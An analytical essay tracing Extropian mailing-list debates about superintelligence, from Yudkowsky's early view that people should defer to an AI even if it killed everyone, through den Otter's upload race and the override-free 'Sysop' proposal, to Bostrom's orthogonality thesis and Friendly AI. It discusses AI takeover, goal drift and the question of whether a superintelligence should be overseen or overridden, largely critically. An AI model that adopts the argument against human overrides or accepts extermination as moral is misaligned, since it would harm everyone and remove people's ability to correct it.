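In January 1999 a member named Chris Wolcomb proposed an Anti-Singularity Party. He regarded the Singularity as an assault on his freedom, and asked why stopping people from building seed AIs was any worse than their forcing him to be absorbed or weeded out. Anders Sandberg agreed that the list's idea of the Singularity had become defeatist and collectivist. But he thought that starting a fight to prevent a Singularity strayed from the Extropian Principles, and suggested that people make themselves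 powerful enough to resist. This reply underrates Wolcomb's case, because neighbours who take a bomb away from a man assembling it in their block of flats have not started the fight. It is still hard to decide how dangerous an AI project must be before it resembles the bomb, and the Principles contain no guidance on that.

Another member replied the next day that a reptile's mind might have dreaded the arrival of the mammal's cortex, although we are glad to have the extra layers. This analogy is a good reason not to fear additions to one's own mind, but it doesn't justify welcoming a separate machine. The mammal kept the older parts of its brain, whereas a machine that takes a person apart for materials keeps nothing of that person.

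### Hughes and the Borg

Paul Hughes had made the distinction in his argument with Yudkowsky the month before. He said his first allegiance was to himself, then to the people he cared about most, and only then to the Singularity. He wanted to take part in a higher intelligence, but as "a transformation of my ego rather than a deletion of it". He would not give up his life so that a superintelligence could evolve, just as he would not expect a child with an intellectual disability to die so that he could evolve.

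Hughes also argued that his own awareness should come first because he was 99.9% sure of it and less sure of everything else, including any reasoning about the Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that this confused certainty with desire. He said he was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, and added, "But we all know which we prefer."

Hughes tried again on 6 December with an example from *Star Trek*. The Borg are a collective that absorbs other species by force in pursuit of perfection, and the Organians are beings who have outgrown their bodies. Hughes thought either kind of intelligence might offer an infinite payoff. Since he was surer of his own awareness than of any Singularity, he would resist the Borg and keep his chance of becoming something like an Organian. He asked what Yudkowsky would do if the Borg arrived that day.

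Expected value can't rank two infinite payoffs, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. Choosing the likelier payoff is then a sensible way to break the tie. But Hughes used the probability that he was already aware, when the relevant probability is that of becoming an Organian. A person can be certain that he is aware without having any idea whether he will ever stop needing a body.

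The example works better without the probabilities. The Borg are more advanced than we are, and by absorbing Hughes they would advance a little further. They might use his knowledge and parts of his brain. But Hughes wanted to become something greater himself, and he would have lost that. He therefore has a reason to resist which the Borg do not share. Fabulich would describe this kind of reason three months later.

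### Den Otter against every other Power

Den Otter had already argued in September 1998 that the first superintelligences should be humans who had been gradually uploaded and enhanced, not AIs. Yudkowsky objected that improving human brains would take at least a decade, and that he trusted humans even less than AIs. The next day den Otter weighed the risk that a disaster would destroy the world in the extra time needed to raise humans to superintelligence against the risk that an AI would kill everyone if people took the quicker route. He thought that the main question should be "what's safer", not "what's easier", and that moving into space would make waiting safer.

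By March 1999 den Otter was calling any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because no human could predict what it would do. He argued that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend. He wrote that objective morality "can go and kiss my ass" if it required him to die.

He also gave a more careful reason for staying alive, which is that it gives him time to think about questions such as whether morality is objective. Death is irreversible, so someone who doesn't know what is right has some reason to avoid it until he finds out. That reason would no longer apply if a superintelligence found the answer and could prove it to him, though den Otter would presumably still have refused to die.

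Den Otter's rule against letting anyone else go first applied to people as well as machines. Michael Lorrey, another member, pointed out that if everyone followed it, nobody would ever upload. He suggested screening the first candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only people who lied badly, and that even the most benevolent person might turn into a genocidal Power. He wanted a small group to pool its money, sign a contract and transcend at the same moment.

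Den Otter was defending his own survival, not humanity's. In March 2000 he wrote that if wiping out everyone else was the most logical course, all ascending minds would take it. His demands would have been met even if he became a superintelligence and nobody else survived. For the rest of us, it would make little difference whether the mind that displaced us had started as a program or as a human.

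If den Otter's wish to live gives him a reason to reject being replaced, then each of six billion people has a similar reason. Together, these reasons make a strong case against letting any person or machine risk everyone's lives, but den Otter could not make that case without giving up his own plan to become posthuman first.

### The practical case for building AI quickly

Yudkowsky argued to den Otter that even someone who cared only about his own survival should want an AI soon. He did not try to convince him that it would be good for machines to succeed people. He expected nanotechnology to produce world-destroying weapons long before it could upload a person, and in 1999 he put the first human Power, or superintelligence, at about 2040, twenty years after the first superintelligent AI. He thought that if AI Powers were hostile, human ones almost certainly would be too, so only the first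 human to transcend would survive. He considered how an AI would treat people a coin flip, but if it went well, everybody could benefit.

In January 2000 Yudkowsky also argued that den Otter might not survive winning the race to become a Power. If becoming a Power might destroy a man's concern for others, it might equally destroy his concern for himself, and den Otter could then overwrite himself with something more efficient. A Power would need to survive to achieve almost anything, but this gives it a reason only to preserve some working mind, which need not be recognisably den Otter's.

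Yudkowsky's figures look overwhelming:

| Route | Chance that a given person survives |
|---|---|
| One winner from the whole human race | 1 in 6 billion |
| One winner, for a very well-placed competitor | At most 1 in 100 |
| One winner from a group of 1,000 who upload together | At most 1 in 1,000, or 0.1% |
| An AI that protects everyone | 30% |

Den Otter objected that he was competing with a small financial and technological elite, not with six billion people, and that most of this elite didn't understand what they were working on. His objection rules out the first row, but the third row already assumes a small group.

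When den Otter asked where the numbers came from, Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air", but he was willing to defend a range of 10% to 70%. He thought a higher estimate was unjustified, partly because we see no sign of other civilisations that have succeeded. A lower one, he argued, would mean being more than 90% sure that the plan would fail, and nobody knew enough to be that sure.

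That last step is a mistake. If a plan has five independent stages and each has a 60% chance of working, the whole plan has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of working. Someone can be quite unsure about every stage and still have good reason to put the plan's chance of success below 10%.

But the 30% hardly matters to the comparison, because even 10% is a hundred times better than 0.1%. The input that decides it is the assumption that only one member of the group can survive. Let *q* be the chance that a group of *n* people manages to upload before a war or a rival AI intervenes. Let *k* be the chance that they then become Powers together and keep the peace. If they fail to keep it, one of them wins. Each member's chance of survival is:

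*q* × [*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*]

| *q* | *k* | *n* | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 3% |

The first row shows Yudkowsky's figure of 0.1%. Making the group smaller improves the odds only slightly, whereas a 30% chance of peace makes uploading as good as the AI if the group is certain to get that far.

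Den Otter saw that this was the weak point. He argued that Powers who could all destroy one another would be clever enough to make a deal, as the nuclear states had, so uploads should have a 10% to 70% chance too. On 26 March Yudkowsky conceded much of this, giving a stand-off between established Powers a 20% to 40% chance of being stable. But he denied that den Otter's group could ever reach one, because each improvement to a mind speeds up the next, and the first member to pull slightly ahead would have every reason to seize control before someone else did.

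This reply is persuasive about how hard it would be to keep a thousand people level with one another throughout a runaway process. But Yudkowsky held uploading and AI to different standards. He counted every hurdle against uploading and concluded that its chance of success was negligible. He gave the AI a chance of at least 10%, arguing that nobody knew enough to go lower, although it too had to arrive before the war, keep its goals and survive its programmers' mistakes.

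In March 1999 Yudkowsky said he would trust Elisson, the AI he was designing, over any human, including himself, because he could see its source code. Mindplex reported that at the reunion debate in January 2026 he argued that nobody can inspect how large language models work. He was right that AI would advance faster than uploading, but his reason for trusting Elisson does not apply to the AIs that people built.

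More has also argued for speed. He said at the reunion that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help, so not using it is also risky. Yudkowsky now argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. Both appeal to survival, but they disagree about whether ageing or superintelligence is the greater threat to it.

### The Sysop

On 12 March 2000, Yudkowsky reopened the argument in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000) by proposing that programmers build a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would let den Otter upload himself and grow, but not harm anyone else. To enforce this, it would have to stay more intelligent than he was. It would probably also control his access to the physical world, much as an operating system controls a program's access to the disk.

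The plan depended on what Yudkowsky called "momentum". If there were no ultimate goal that every advanced mind would have to adopt, the Sysop would keep following its original instructions because it would have no other goal to pursue. It would have no contrary desires to suppress. Humanity would lose control of its future but would not be replaced, since people could live on under the machine's protection and even become Powers themselves.

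Yudkowsky thought that den Otter's own group would end up building a machine to keep the peace among its members. He asked den Otter to suppose that a thousand people had uploaded and that attack was stronger than defence. Without a peace treaty, they would fight until one was left. Since they could not trust one another, they would need a machine to enforce the treaty and divide the Solar System equally. Another member, sayke, asked to take the machine's role himself. Yudkowsky refused because he couldn't see sayke's source code either.

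A guaranteed thousandth of the Solar System is better than a one-in-a-thousand chance of all of it only if extra matter brings diminishing benefits. Yudkowsky later gave den Otter a 10% to 70% chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with under the AI plan, and a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of getting 10⁵⁶ by uploading. The expected number of particles is therefore at most 7 × 10⁴⁶ under the AI plan and at least 10⁴⁷ by uploading. Someone who valued every particle equally should have chosen uploading, even at Yudkowsky's lowest odds for it.

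Yudkowsky answered that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. Den Otter doubted that anyone short of a superintelligence could know this. But he agreed that he cared more about threats than about particles, so he couldn't rely much on the comparison of mass and fun.

Den Otter was troubled by being at the Sysop's mercy, and asked who would monitor it. Yudkowsky replied that he had considered an override for the programmers, but thought that planning one would do more harm than good because of the public anxiety it would cause. Instead, they would have to get the design right the first time, by making it tolerant of flaws. Public anxiety is an odd argument against an override, since most people would surely be more anxious about a machine that nobody could stop. There are better arguments, such as the danger that a programmer would abuse the override.

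Den Otter also doubted that the Sysop would keep its goals. He thought that a wish to protect humans was as arbitrary as a favourite colour, while survival was useful to any mind, so the Sysop might eventually decide to get rid of humans. Yudkowsky rightly replied that survival is useful because it helps a mind achieve its other goals, and a machine whose goal is to protect people can't serve that goal by killing them.

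Den Otter replied that a glitch could delete the machine's original goal, after which killing people might make perfect sense. Yudkowsky accepted full responsibility for estimating that risk without bias.

They also disagreed about how long the danger would last. Yudkowsky said that anyone who survived the first few hours would be safe forever. Den Otter thought it close to a mathematical certainty that a longer life gives more opportunities for something to go wrong. He was right that the total risk can only grow, but it need not approach 100%. A constant risk of one in a million each year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, but if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total stays below 2%. Yudkowsky expected the second pattern because he thought a mind would soon finish all the important reasoning about its basic goals, though he had no evidence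 for this beyond his view of how minds work.

Den Otter objected even to a Sysop that worked perfectly. He asked how the list would react if a government proposed to put a chip in everyone's head to stop them from harming one another. He guessed that most members would be furious, and asked whether greater intelligence made such coercion acceptable. Yudkowsky answered that people rightly distrust governments because humans have evolved to be corruptible. He argued that a machine with a different history would be no more likely to become corrupt than a robot would be to lust after women.

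If he was right, people need not fear that the guardian will abuse its power, but they may object to an honest guardian too. More's Principles allow some restraints, since they support the rule of law, and someone who is prevented from murdering his neighbour has not lost a freedom he was entitled to. They also accept strict communities as long as members are free to leave, but nobody could leave the Sysop. When Yudkowsky urged den Otter to think of the Sysop as an operating system rather than an enemy, den Otter replied that as a Windows 95 user he knew it could be both. He also said he would rather be master of a small domain than go everywhere with a partial prison inside his head.

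Yudkowsky said den Otter wanted to be "in the driver's seat, even if it kills you". He argued that control is only a means to survival, so choosing it is irrational when it makes survival less likely. This is correct if den Otter wanted only to survive, but he had said that he cared about his survival and freedom. A prisoner who risks his life to escape may understand the odds and value freedom enough to accept them.

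Den Otter also took Yudkowsky to believe that a superintelligence would be entitled to do as it pleased with us because superior intelligence meant superior morality. He objected that the same reasoning would allow people to kill or torture animals, infants and people with intellectual disabilities. Yudkowsky denied that intelligence gave anyone such a right. He thought that a mind above some level of intelligence could see which moral decisions were correct, and that we would agree with its reasoning if we were clever enough.

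That distinguishes him from de Garis, who thought greater minds were worth more. A doctor may know better than her patient without being worth more than he is, and we still don't let her operate on him against his will. Superior knowledge therefore isn't enough to justify coercion. Den Otter pointed out that once we were clever enough, we might all "inevitably" agree that it made sense to take lower life forms apart. "Fat comfort to *them*", he added. Whether a superintelligence would see moral truths is a separate question.

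### Whether one action suits everyone

Yudkowsky believed he and den Otter did not need to agree on values. On 18 March he told den Otter that the correct action was "invariant under selfishness, altruism, and Externalism". A selfish person wants to live, an altruist wants everyone to live, and an Externalist wants a superintelligence to find and do whatever is objectively right. Yudkowsky thought all three should support building the Sysop quickly, and he hoped to persuade all the leading Extropians and their organisations of this.

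The three probably agree if the only choice is between an AI with a 30% chance of saving everyone and uploading with a 0.1% chance of saving one person. But they disagree about when to build the AI and what to put in it.

In the earlier example, a year of careful work would raise people's odds of good treatment from 50% to 60%, at a 5% risk of a war that kills everyone first. A healthy young egoist should wait, because waiting would raise his chance of survival from 50% to 57%. An altruist should also wait, because that gain is larger than the roughly 1% of humanity who would die during the year. An egoist with a 50% chance of dying of cancer within the year should want the AI now, because waiting would cut his chance of survival from 50% to under 29%. Yudkowsky's Externalist should also want it now. He expects any superintelligence to do what is right, so for him the delay only adds a 5%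 risk that there will never be one.

They would also disagree about the design. Yudkowsky described the Sysop's protective rules as suggestions, which would apply only if it failed to discover an objective purpose. Any such purpose would take precedence over altruism, and so over den Otter's safety, which means the protection would lapse in the case den Otter feared most. Yudkowsky told him that if the machine found an objective meaning, one of them would think it good and the other bad, and that they were "fundamentally and mortally opposed". He believed that neither of them could influence the result, and he found this fortunate. If programmers could influence it, the egoist and the Externalist would want different machines.

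He had looked for a compromise in which a seed AI might stop improving before it could discover an objective morality, upload everyone, give them a couple of thousand subjective years to enjoy themselves, and then continue. Yudkowsky doubted that the pause would hold, because an AI unsure whether pausing was right would tend to make itself a little smarter to check. Den Otter thought it would keep doing this forever without reaching an answer. He suggested that the machines should raise everybody to about the same level and then shut themselves down. He was also willing to support a temporary Sysop if the situation became desperate. These proposals show that the two men could agree on a good deal when the machine's authority was temporary.

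Another member thought the dispute mattered less than either of them supposed, because thousands of laboratories would shape the future whatever the two of them decided. He added that virtually nobody on the list except Yudkowsky believed in an absolute morality, and that he knew of no one else who found it comforting that a Power might wipe us out because it was the right thing to do. If he was right, the supposed consensus would have had to include many people who wanted protection from one of its three aims.

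In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a later essay about his younger self, Yudkowsky explains why the claim had mattered so much to him. He could not bear the idea of people fighting over the Singularity, and he thought he had proved that they had no justifiable conflict of interest. Then he noticed that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life was meaningless, which would give them a reason to support a different project from his. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his work and probably did not want to die.

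## Whether a superintelligence would be moral: Bostrom's objection and Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky saw no need to protect people like Atkins from a superintelligence, because he expected it to do whatever was right. He assumed that a highly intelligent mind would recognise what was right and that this would motivate it to act. But intelligent people often don't recognise what is right, and people who do recognise it often aren't motivated to act on it. A clever man may never notice that he humiliates his wife at parties, and a con man may know why it is wrong to take a widow's savings and still take them.

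In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky traces his assumption to arguments with adults. His parents told him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, which he regarded as a refusal to face facts. When someone later told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, he saw the same refusal. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and he thought a chimpanzee could never understand the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each gains by cheating. He concluded that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality".

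The chimpanzee example shows that some moral ideas take intelligence to understand. But a prisoner who understands the prisoner's dilemma perfectly may still cheat, because he gains by it.

### Bostrom's objection

In December 1998 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that if something really was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind a superintelligence. If it didn't, Yudkowsky admitted, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying it. This is a poor test because if the machine killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the result.

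Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral. Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should be impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it acted accordingly would depend on how altruistic it was. He therefore wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives, presumably tied to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

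Some brilliant people are immoral, but that doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would be moral, since Yudkowsky could say that the intelligence needed to guarantee morality is higher than any human's. He would then need a reason to believe that such a threshold exists. Bostrom needed only to raise doubt, because if there is a fair chance that a superintelligence won't care what is right, it would be reckless to rely on it to be moral.

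On 6 December Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the machine recognised one thing as good when its programmers had built in another. He thought it might try to remove the source of the conflict, and he would prefer to be in another galaxy when it did. He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming, and Yudkowsky would prefer a quick death to that.

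This example rests on Yudkowsky's argument that any mistake in a seed AI's original values would either cancel out or grow as the AI repeatedly rewrote itself. Suppose, for illustration, that it rewrites itself a hundred times. If each rewrite shrinks the mistake by a tenth, less than one part in 37,000 remains. If each rewrite enlarges it by a tenth, the mistake ends up nearly 14,000 times its original size.

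Yudkowsky hoped that errors would cancel out as the machine converged on the truth. He wanted programmers to make it look for correct answers, using "a tight chain of pure logic", instead of giving it particular values. But they would still have to specify what counted as a correct answer, and a mistake there could grow just as fast. A mistake might also stay the same size if the machine judged every rewrite of itself by the values it already had. Yudkowsky relied on something like this fifteen months later, when he expected the Sysop to keep its original instructions.

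Yudkowsky gave built-in values a 1% chance of leading to paradise in a case where people would otherwise be exterminated. Even then, people would have to stop enhancing their intelligence or accept similar constraints on their own minds. He thought lasting constraints on human minds would cut the odds to one in 10,000. If the alternative really is extermination, that is still better than no chance. His case against trying therefore depends on how likely the attempt is to produce a hell, and he gave no figure for that.

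Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that programmers would not have to spell everything out. Even if people's moral system existed only implicitly, in how they use words like "good", a superintelligence could work out what it was and how they meant it to apply. It would presumably understand that nobody who asked it to keep humans alive had wanted an eternity of screaming. The programmers would have to choose a moral system in which human survival and people's gradual change into posthumans mattered greatly, and give the machine a strong desire to follow it. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked."

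He thought safeguards could reduce that risk. For example, programmers could add a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic vote. Yudkowsky's bored immortals could then vote to end their confinement. The clause would work only if the machine let the right people vote, so it too would need a definition of "human", or at least a machine that understood what its programmers meant by the word.

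Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before the truck picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat. Whether that would work depends on whether the goals people give a machine at the start will still guide it later.

They also disagreed about taking time for precautions. Yudkowsky asked when it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. Less intelligence is better in an opponent, just as a bank is safer if the burglar is not a genius. Bostrom thought people should take as many precautions as they had time for. He had wanted to discuss how to control a superintelligence another day, but Yudkowsky pressed him to do it at once. Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper on it over the Christmas holiday.

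### Refusing martyrdom

Bostrom had also said that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to them, whether or not this was moral. Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be immoral, as bad as torturing children to death and "with a much higher certainty of evil". His certainty is strange, because that same week he had insisted that nobody knew what objective morality required, and had put the chance that human awareness was good at 40%.

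He may have meant only that it is wrong to insist on an outcome regardless of whether it is right. But that applies equally to every outcome, including human extinction, so it is no reason to think kindness to humans in particular is wrong.

Bostrom answered that even if it were slightly immoral to favour human survival, people should do it simply because they want to survive. He said that Yudkowsky was asking too much if he wanted people to engineer "our own martyrdom", and that he would not vote for it.

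He could have made this point without conceding any immorality. Most people think that a healthy woman may refuse to give up her heart and lungs, even if they would save two strangers. She may refuse because she is not morally required to sacrifice everything. Likewise, people who decline to build a machine that would kill them wrong no one, even if the machine would have done marvellous things.

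"Martyrdom" is also a flattering word for what Yudkowsky was prepared to accept, because martyrs choose only their own deaths for a cause. A programmer who builds a machine that kills everyone makes that choice for six billion other people, most of whom have never heard of the cause.

### Human survival as moral insurance

Bostrom also had an argument for someone who cared only about doing what was right. He admitted that a few humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but thought the universe had enough for people to be generous. If human life turned out to have great moral value and people had let a selfish superintelligence destroy it, he argued, the result would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. He therefore called protecting humanity a "wise moral insurance policy".

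Bostrom gave no figures, but the reasoning is easy to set out. Let *c* be the share of all available resources that it would take to keep humans alive, and let *p* be the probability that human life has great moral value. If it does, let *v* be the value of human survival, as a fraction of everything the available resources could otherwise achieve. The insurance is worth buying if:

*p*·*v* > *c*

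Suppose that people need the resources of one star in a galaxy of 100 billion, so that *c* is 10⁻¹¹.

| *p* | *v* | Expected gain (*p*·*v*) | Gain compared with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 times the cost |
| 40% | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 40,000 times the cost |
| 1% | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹³ | One hundredth of the cost |

In the first row, human life probably has no great value, and would add only a millionth to the total if it did, but the expected benefit of the insurance still far exceeds the resources it uses. The 40% in the second row is Yudkowsky's own estimate of the chance that human awareness is good. The argument fails in the third row because people there are worth no more than whatever else their star could have supported, so a small chance that they have this value does not justify reserving the star for them. With *p* at 1%, the insurance is justified only if human life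 would be worth more than a hundred times what the same resources would otherwise produce.

Yudkowsky could have replied that a moral superintelligence would do this calculation itself and spare people if it was unsure of their value. He would be right, but in that case Bostrom's policy would require no extra sacrifice. The policy is meant for a machine that can do the calculation but doesn't care about the answer.

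A better reply is that the protective clause might itself create the hell Yudkowsky described, if he was right about rigid definitions. That risk matters more than the tiny amount of resources the clause would use. Setting those resources aside, suppose the hell would be as bad as survival would be good. The clause is then worth having only if it is more likely to rescue people from an immoral machine than to trap them in torment. If the torment would be a thousand times as bad as survival would be good, the rescue must be more than a thousand times as likely as the torment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about these odds, and neither had much evidence. But the objection counts against a badly written clause, so it is a reason to learn how to write a better one.

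Yudkowsky used similar arithmetic in March 1999. He thought it logical to devote an octillionth (10⁻²⁷) of available resources to humans if even one species in a septillion (10²⁴) might learn of our extermination and be frightened out of its own Singularity. If each of those Singularities was worth as much as ours, the expected gain would be a thousand times the value of the resources used. An octillionth of the ordinary matter in the observable universe would still outweigh the Earth, so Bostrom was right that generosity would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources.

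They differed in what they were trying to protect. Yudkowsky would have spared people for the sake of other species' superintelligences, not for their own. Yet he thought it vastly more likely that human awareness was good than that any given species could discover humanity's fate. A Singularity might be worth far more than a few billion human lives, but someone willing to guard against a one-in-a-septillion chance should at least have considered guarding against a 40% one.

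### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom generalized his doubt in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, picturing intelligence and goals as axes at right angles, along which minds can vary independently. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very good at all of this and use it only to make paperclips. One exception is that a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal cannot pursue it.

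The thesis requires less than Bostrom had granted Yudkowsky in 1998. A superintelligent paperclip maker could go on making paperclips whether it understood ethics better than anyone else or had never formed a moral opinion.

Yudkowsky later defended the thesis himself. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan whether he denied it, listing it alongside the statements that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found that the other statements had too much jargon for him to be sure, but assumed they all meant roughly the same thing.

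Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis without taking a side on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is moved, at least a little, to do it. Internalism could be true without making superintelligences moral. A machine might be moved by its moral judgements but want paperclips much more. Or it might know everything about how people use the word "right" without making any moral judgements of its own, much as an atheist can be an expert on what believers consider sinful.

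The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected to the way people use the orthogonality thesis. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The thesis, however, uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at achieving goals, so an argument that relies on both ideas uses the word in two senses. This is a fair warning, but exceptional skill at planning might be enough for a machine to take over the world. And a mind that can reflect on its goals need not give them up. A mother can think for years about why she loves her son, and even conclude that her love is a product of evolution, without loving him any less.

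Some moral realists argue that certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. These realists suggest that a perfectly rational mind would drop this preference once it saw how arbitrary it was. That may be true if "perfectly rational" means wanting only what there is reason to want. But under that definition, calling a superintelligence perfectly rational assumes that it will have good goals, and its skill at physics or strategy is not evidence that it will.

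Another common objection is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which minds engineers are likely to build. Engineers don't pick goals at random, and they train today's language models on a lot of human writing, from which the models may acquire human concerns. This objection is correct, so the thesis alone doesn't show that AI will be dangerous. But if a machine turns out kind for this reason, its kindness comes from its training, which is much closer to Bostrom's view in 1998 than to Yudkowsky's.

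### From "immoral" to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually. In March 2000 his Sysop already had instructions to protect people if it found no objective purpose. In April 2001 the Singularity Institute announced a draft called "Friendly AI" to the Extropians. The draft had taken eight months of work, so he had probably started it by late summer 2000.

In January 2001, Fehlinger told the list that Yudkowsky had often treated humanity's ultimate fate as unimportant, as long as people survived to create a superintelligence. Dale Johnstone, another member, objected that Yudkowsky must have meant "human-ness" by "humanity", not the people alive at the time. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it better than he had.

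He then said that three of his positions had stayed the same since he first heard the word "Singularity". One of his main moral reasons for wanting it was still to stop 150,000 people dying every day. He still saw no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity, and he still thought people should get rid of any parts of human-ness that turned out to be a bad idea. Three other positions had changed. He now thought that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity, that it might take extra effort to make a superintelligence friendly, and that the Singularity would come in 2008 instead of 2025. He had also moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI.

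Fehlinger replied that evening that he had been paraphrasing from memory, but did not think he had been careless. He had been reading Yudkowsky's web articles since 1997, and remembered Yudkowsky arguing that rational people should help create a superintelligence, leave humanity's fate to it, and take its side in any apparent conflict, because it would know best. He apologised if he had missed a more recent position, and said he had not meant to suggest that Yudkowsky was a monster.

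The archived posts support Fehlinger's reading and do not fit Johnstone's kinder one. In December 1998 Yudkowsky said he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew that everybody would die, and he was plainly talking about people. "No consequence" is a little too strong, though, because he also said he would hardly be disappointed if people could grow into Powers.

Yudkowsky's list of constants is also doubtful. He had mentioned the 150,000 deaths a day to Bostrom in 1998, but had told him in the same discussion that it made no moral difference to him when the Singularity came, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. At that rate, about 55 billion people would die in a thousand years. As for the absence of conflict, he had told den Otter in March 2000 that they were "mortally opposed" if the machine found an objective meaning. He could still say that humanity and the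 Singularity had no *justified* conflict, even if the superintelligence killed people, because it would be doing what was right and nobody could be justified in opposing that.

*The Singularitarian Principles*, in a version dated January 2000 and revised in April 2001, shows Yudkowsky still between the two views. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be "super-ethical", and that this was "probably true", but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness or love. He hoped for what he called Apotheosis, a future of endless growth for every human being, but refused to hope for it if it went against the ultimate good. If there was no ultimate good, he would choose Apotheosis.

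He also imagined a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity. He suggested that all of humanity might share even this goal, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a war. This idea is still a form of successionism, although he now considered it much less attractive than a future in which people survived. He made the revision three months after thanking Johnstone for defending him.

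Two months later, Yudkowsky's purpose was to make sure that machines were kind to humans, which he had called immoral in 1998. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AIs that can make plans in the real world. He expected such AIs to go far beyond human intelligence, so he ruled out any method that relied on their staying limited or believing something false. One of his short summaries of the goal was to eliminate "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

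Yudkowsky had also come close to Bostrom's answer about definitions. He imagined an AI that turns the whole Solar System into a computer to solve a mathematical problem, exterminating humanity in the process. Everyone who hears this story knows that the AI has behaved badly, and he hoped an AI could acquire the understanding that lets us know this. But he kept part of his old ambition. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would act rightly even if all its programmers were wrong about what was friendly, and would leave them no reason to fear that they should have aimed at something other than friendliness. He added that it would still have to match ordinary ideas of friendliness, such as not killing off humans.

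Yudkowsky did not think at the time that he was giving up his earlier argument. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". The plan made it easier to doubt the old argument, because a mistake would no longer mean the end of the world. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%. But he kept most of his strategy because he never had to admit one large mistake. He dropped a 1999 scheme for a huge open-source AI project, but still wanted to start programming as soon as the Institute had the money.

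A story Yudkowsky was trying to write finally convinced him. Its plot, he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, involved a physical effect that forced the future towards a particular outcome without any thought or evolution. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the effect gave him a third example. He saw that all three narrowed the range of possible futures, and began to think of intelligence as a process that did this and could steer towards any outcome. If a programmer supplied a different ranking of outcomes, the same machinery would follow it just as well.

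He could then see that his old design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. A machine searching for an unknown purpose has reason to collect computers and energy because they are helpful whatever the purpose turns out to be. If it never finds one, it can go on collecting them for ever.

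Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, but the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003. He decided he had to stop and say he was not ready to write the program. He had previously argued for going ahead without full understanding because delay was dangerous too. He now thought the risk could still kill everyone, however good the argument for taking it.

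In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written in May 2004, Yudkowsky revised what a Friendly AI should aim at. Roughly, the AI would try to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would still have to work out the answer, but the answer would now depend on what humans want.

By December of that year, Yudkowsky was openly calling his earlier belief a mistake. He wrote on SL4 that month that what mattered was "the survival of humane life", and that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else threw together a machine that improved itself out of control. He blamed the mistake partly on people who had told him when he was young that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He still thought they were wrong about humans, but in arguing against them he had persuaded himself, wrongly, that the two were linked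 in AIs as well.

### What had gone wrong in the argument

Yudkowsky explained his earlier mistake most fully in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, in September 2008. He wrote that he had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had then assumed that whatever could compel every possible mind was also what people mean by "right". He now saw no justification for either assumption.

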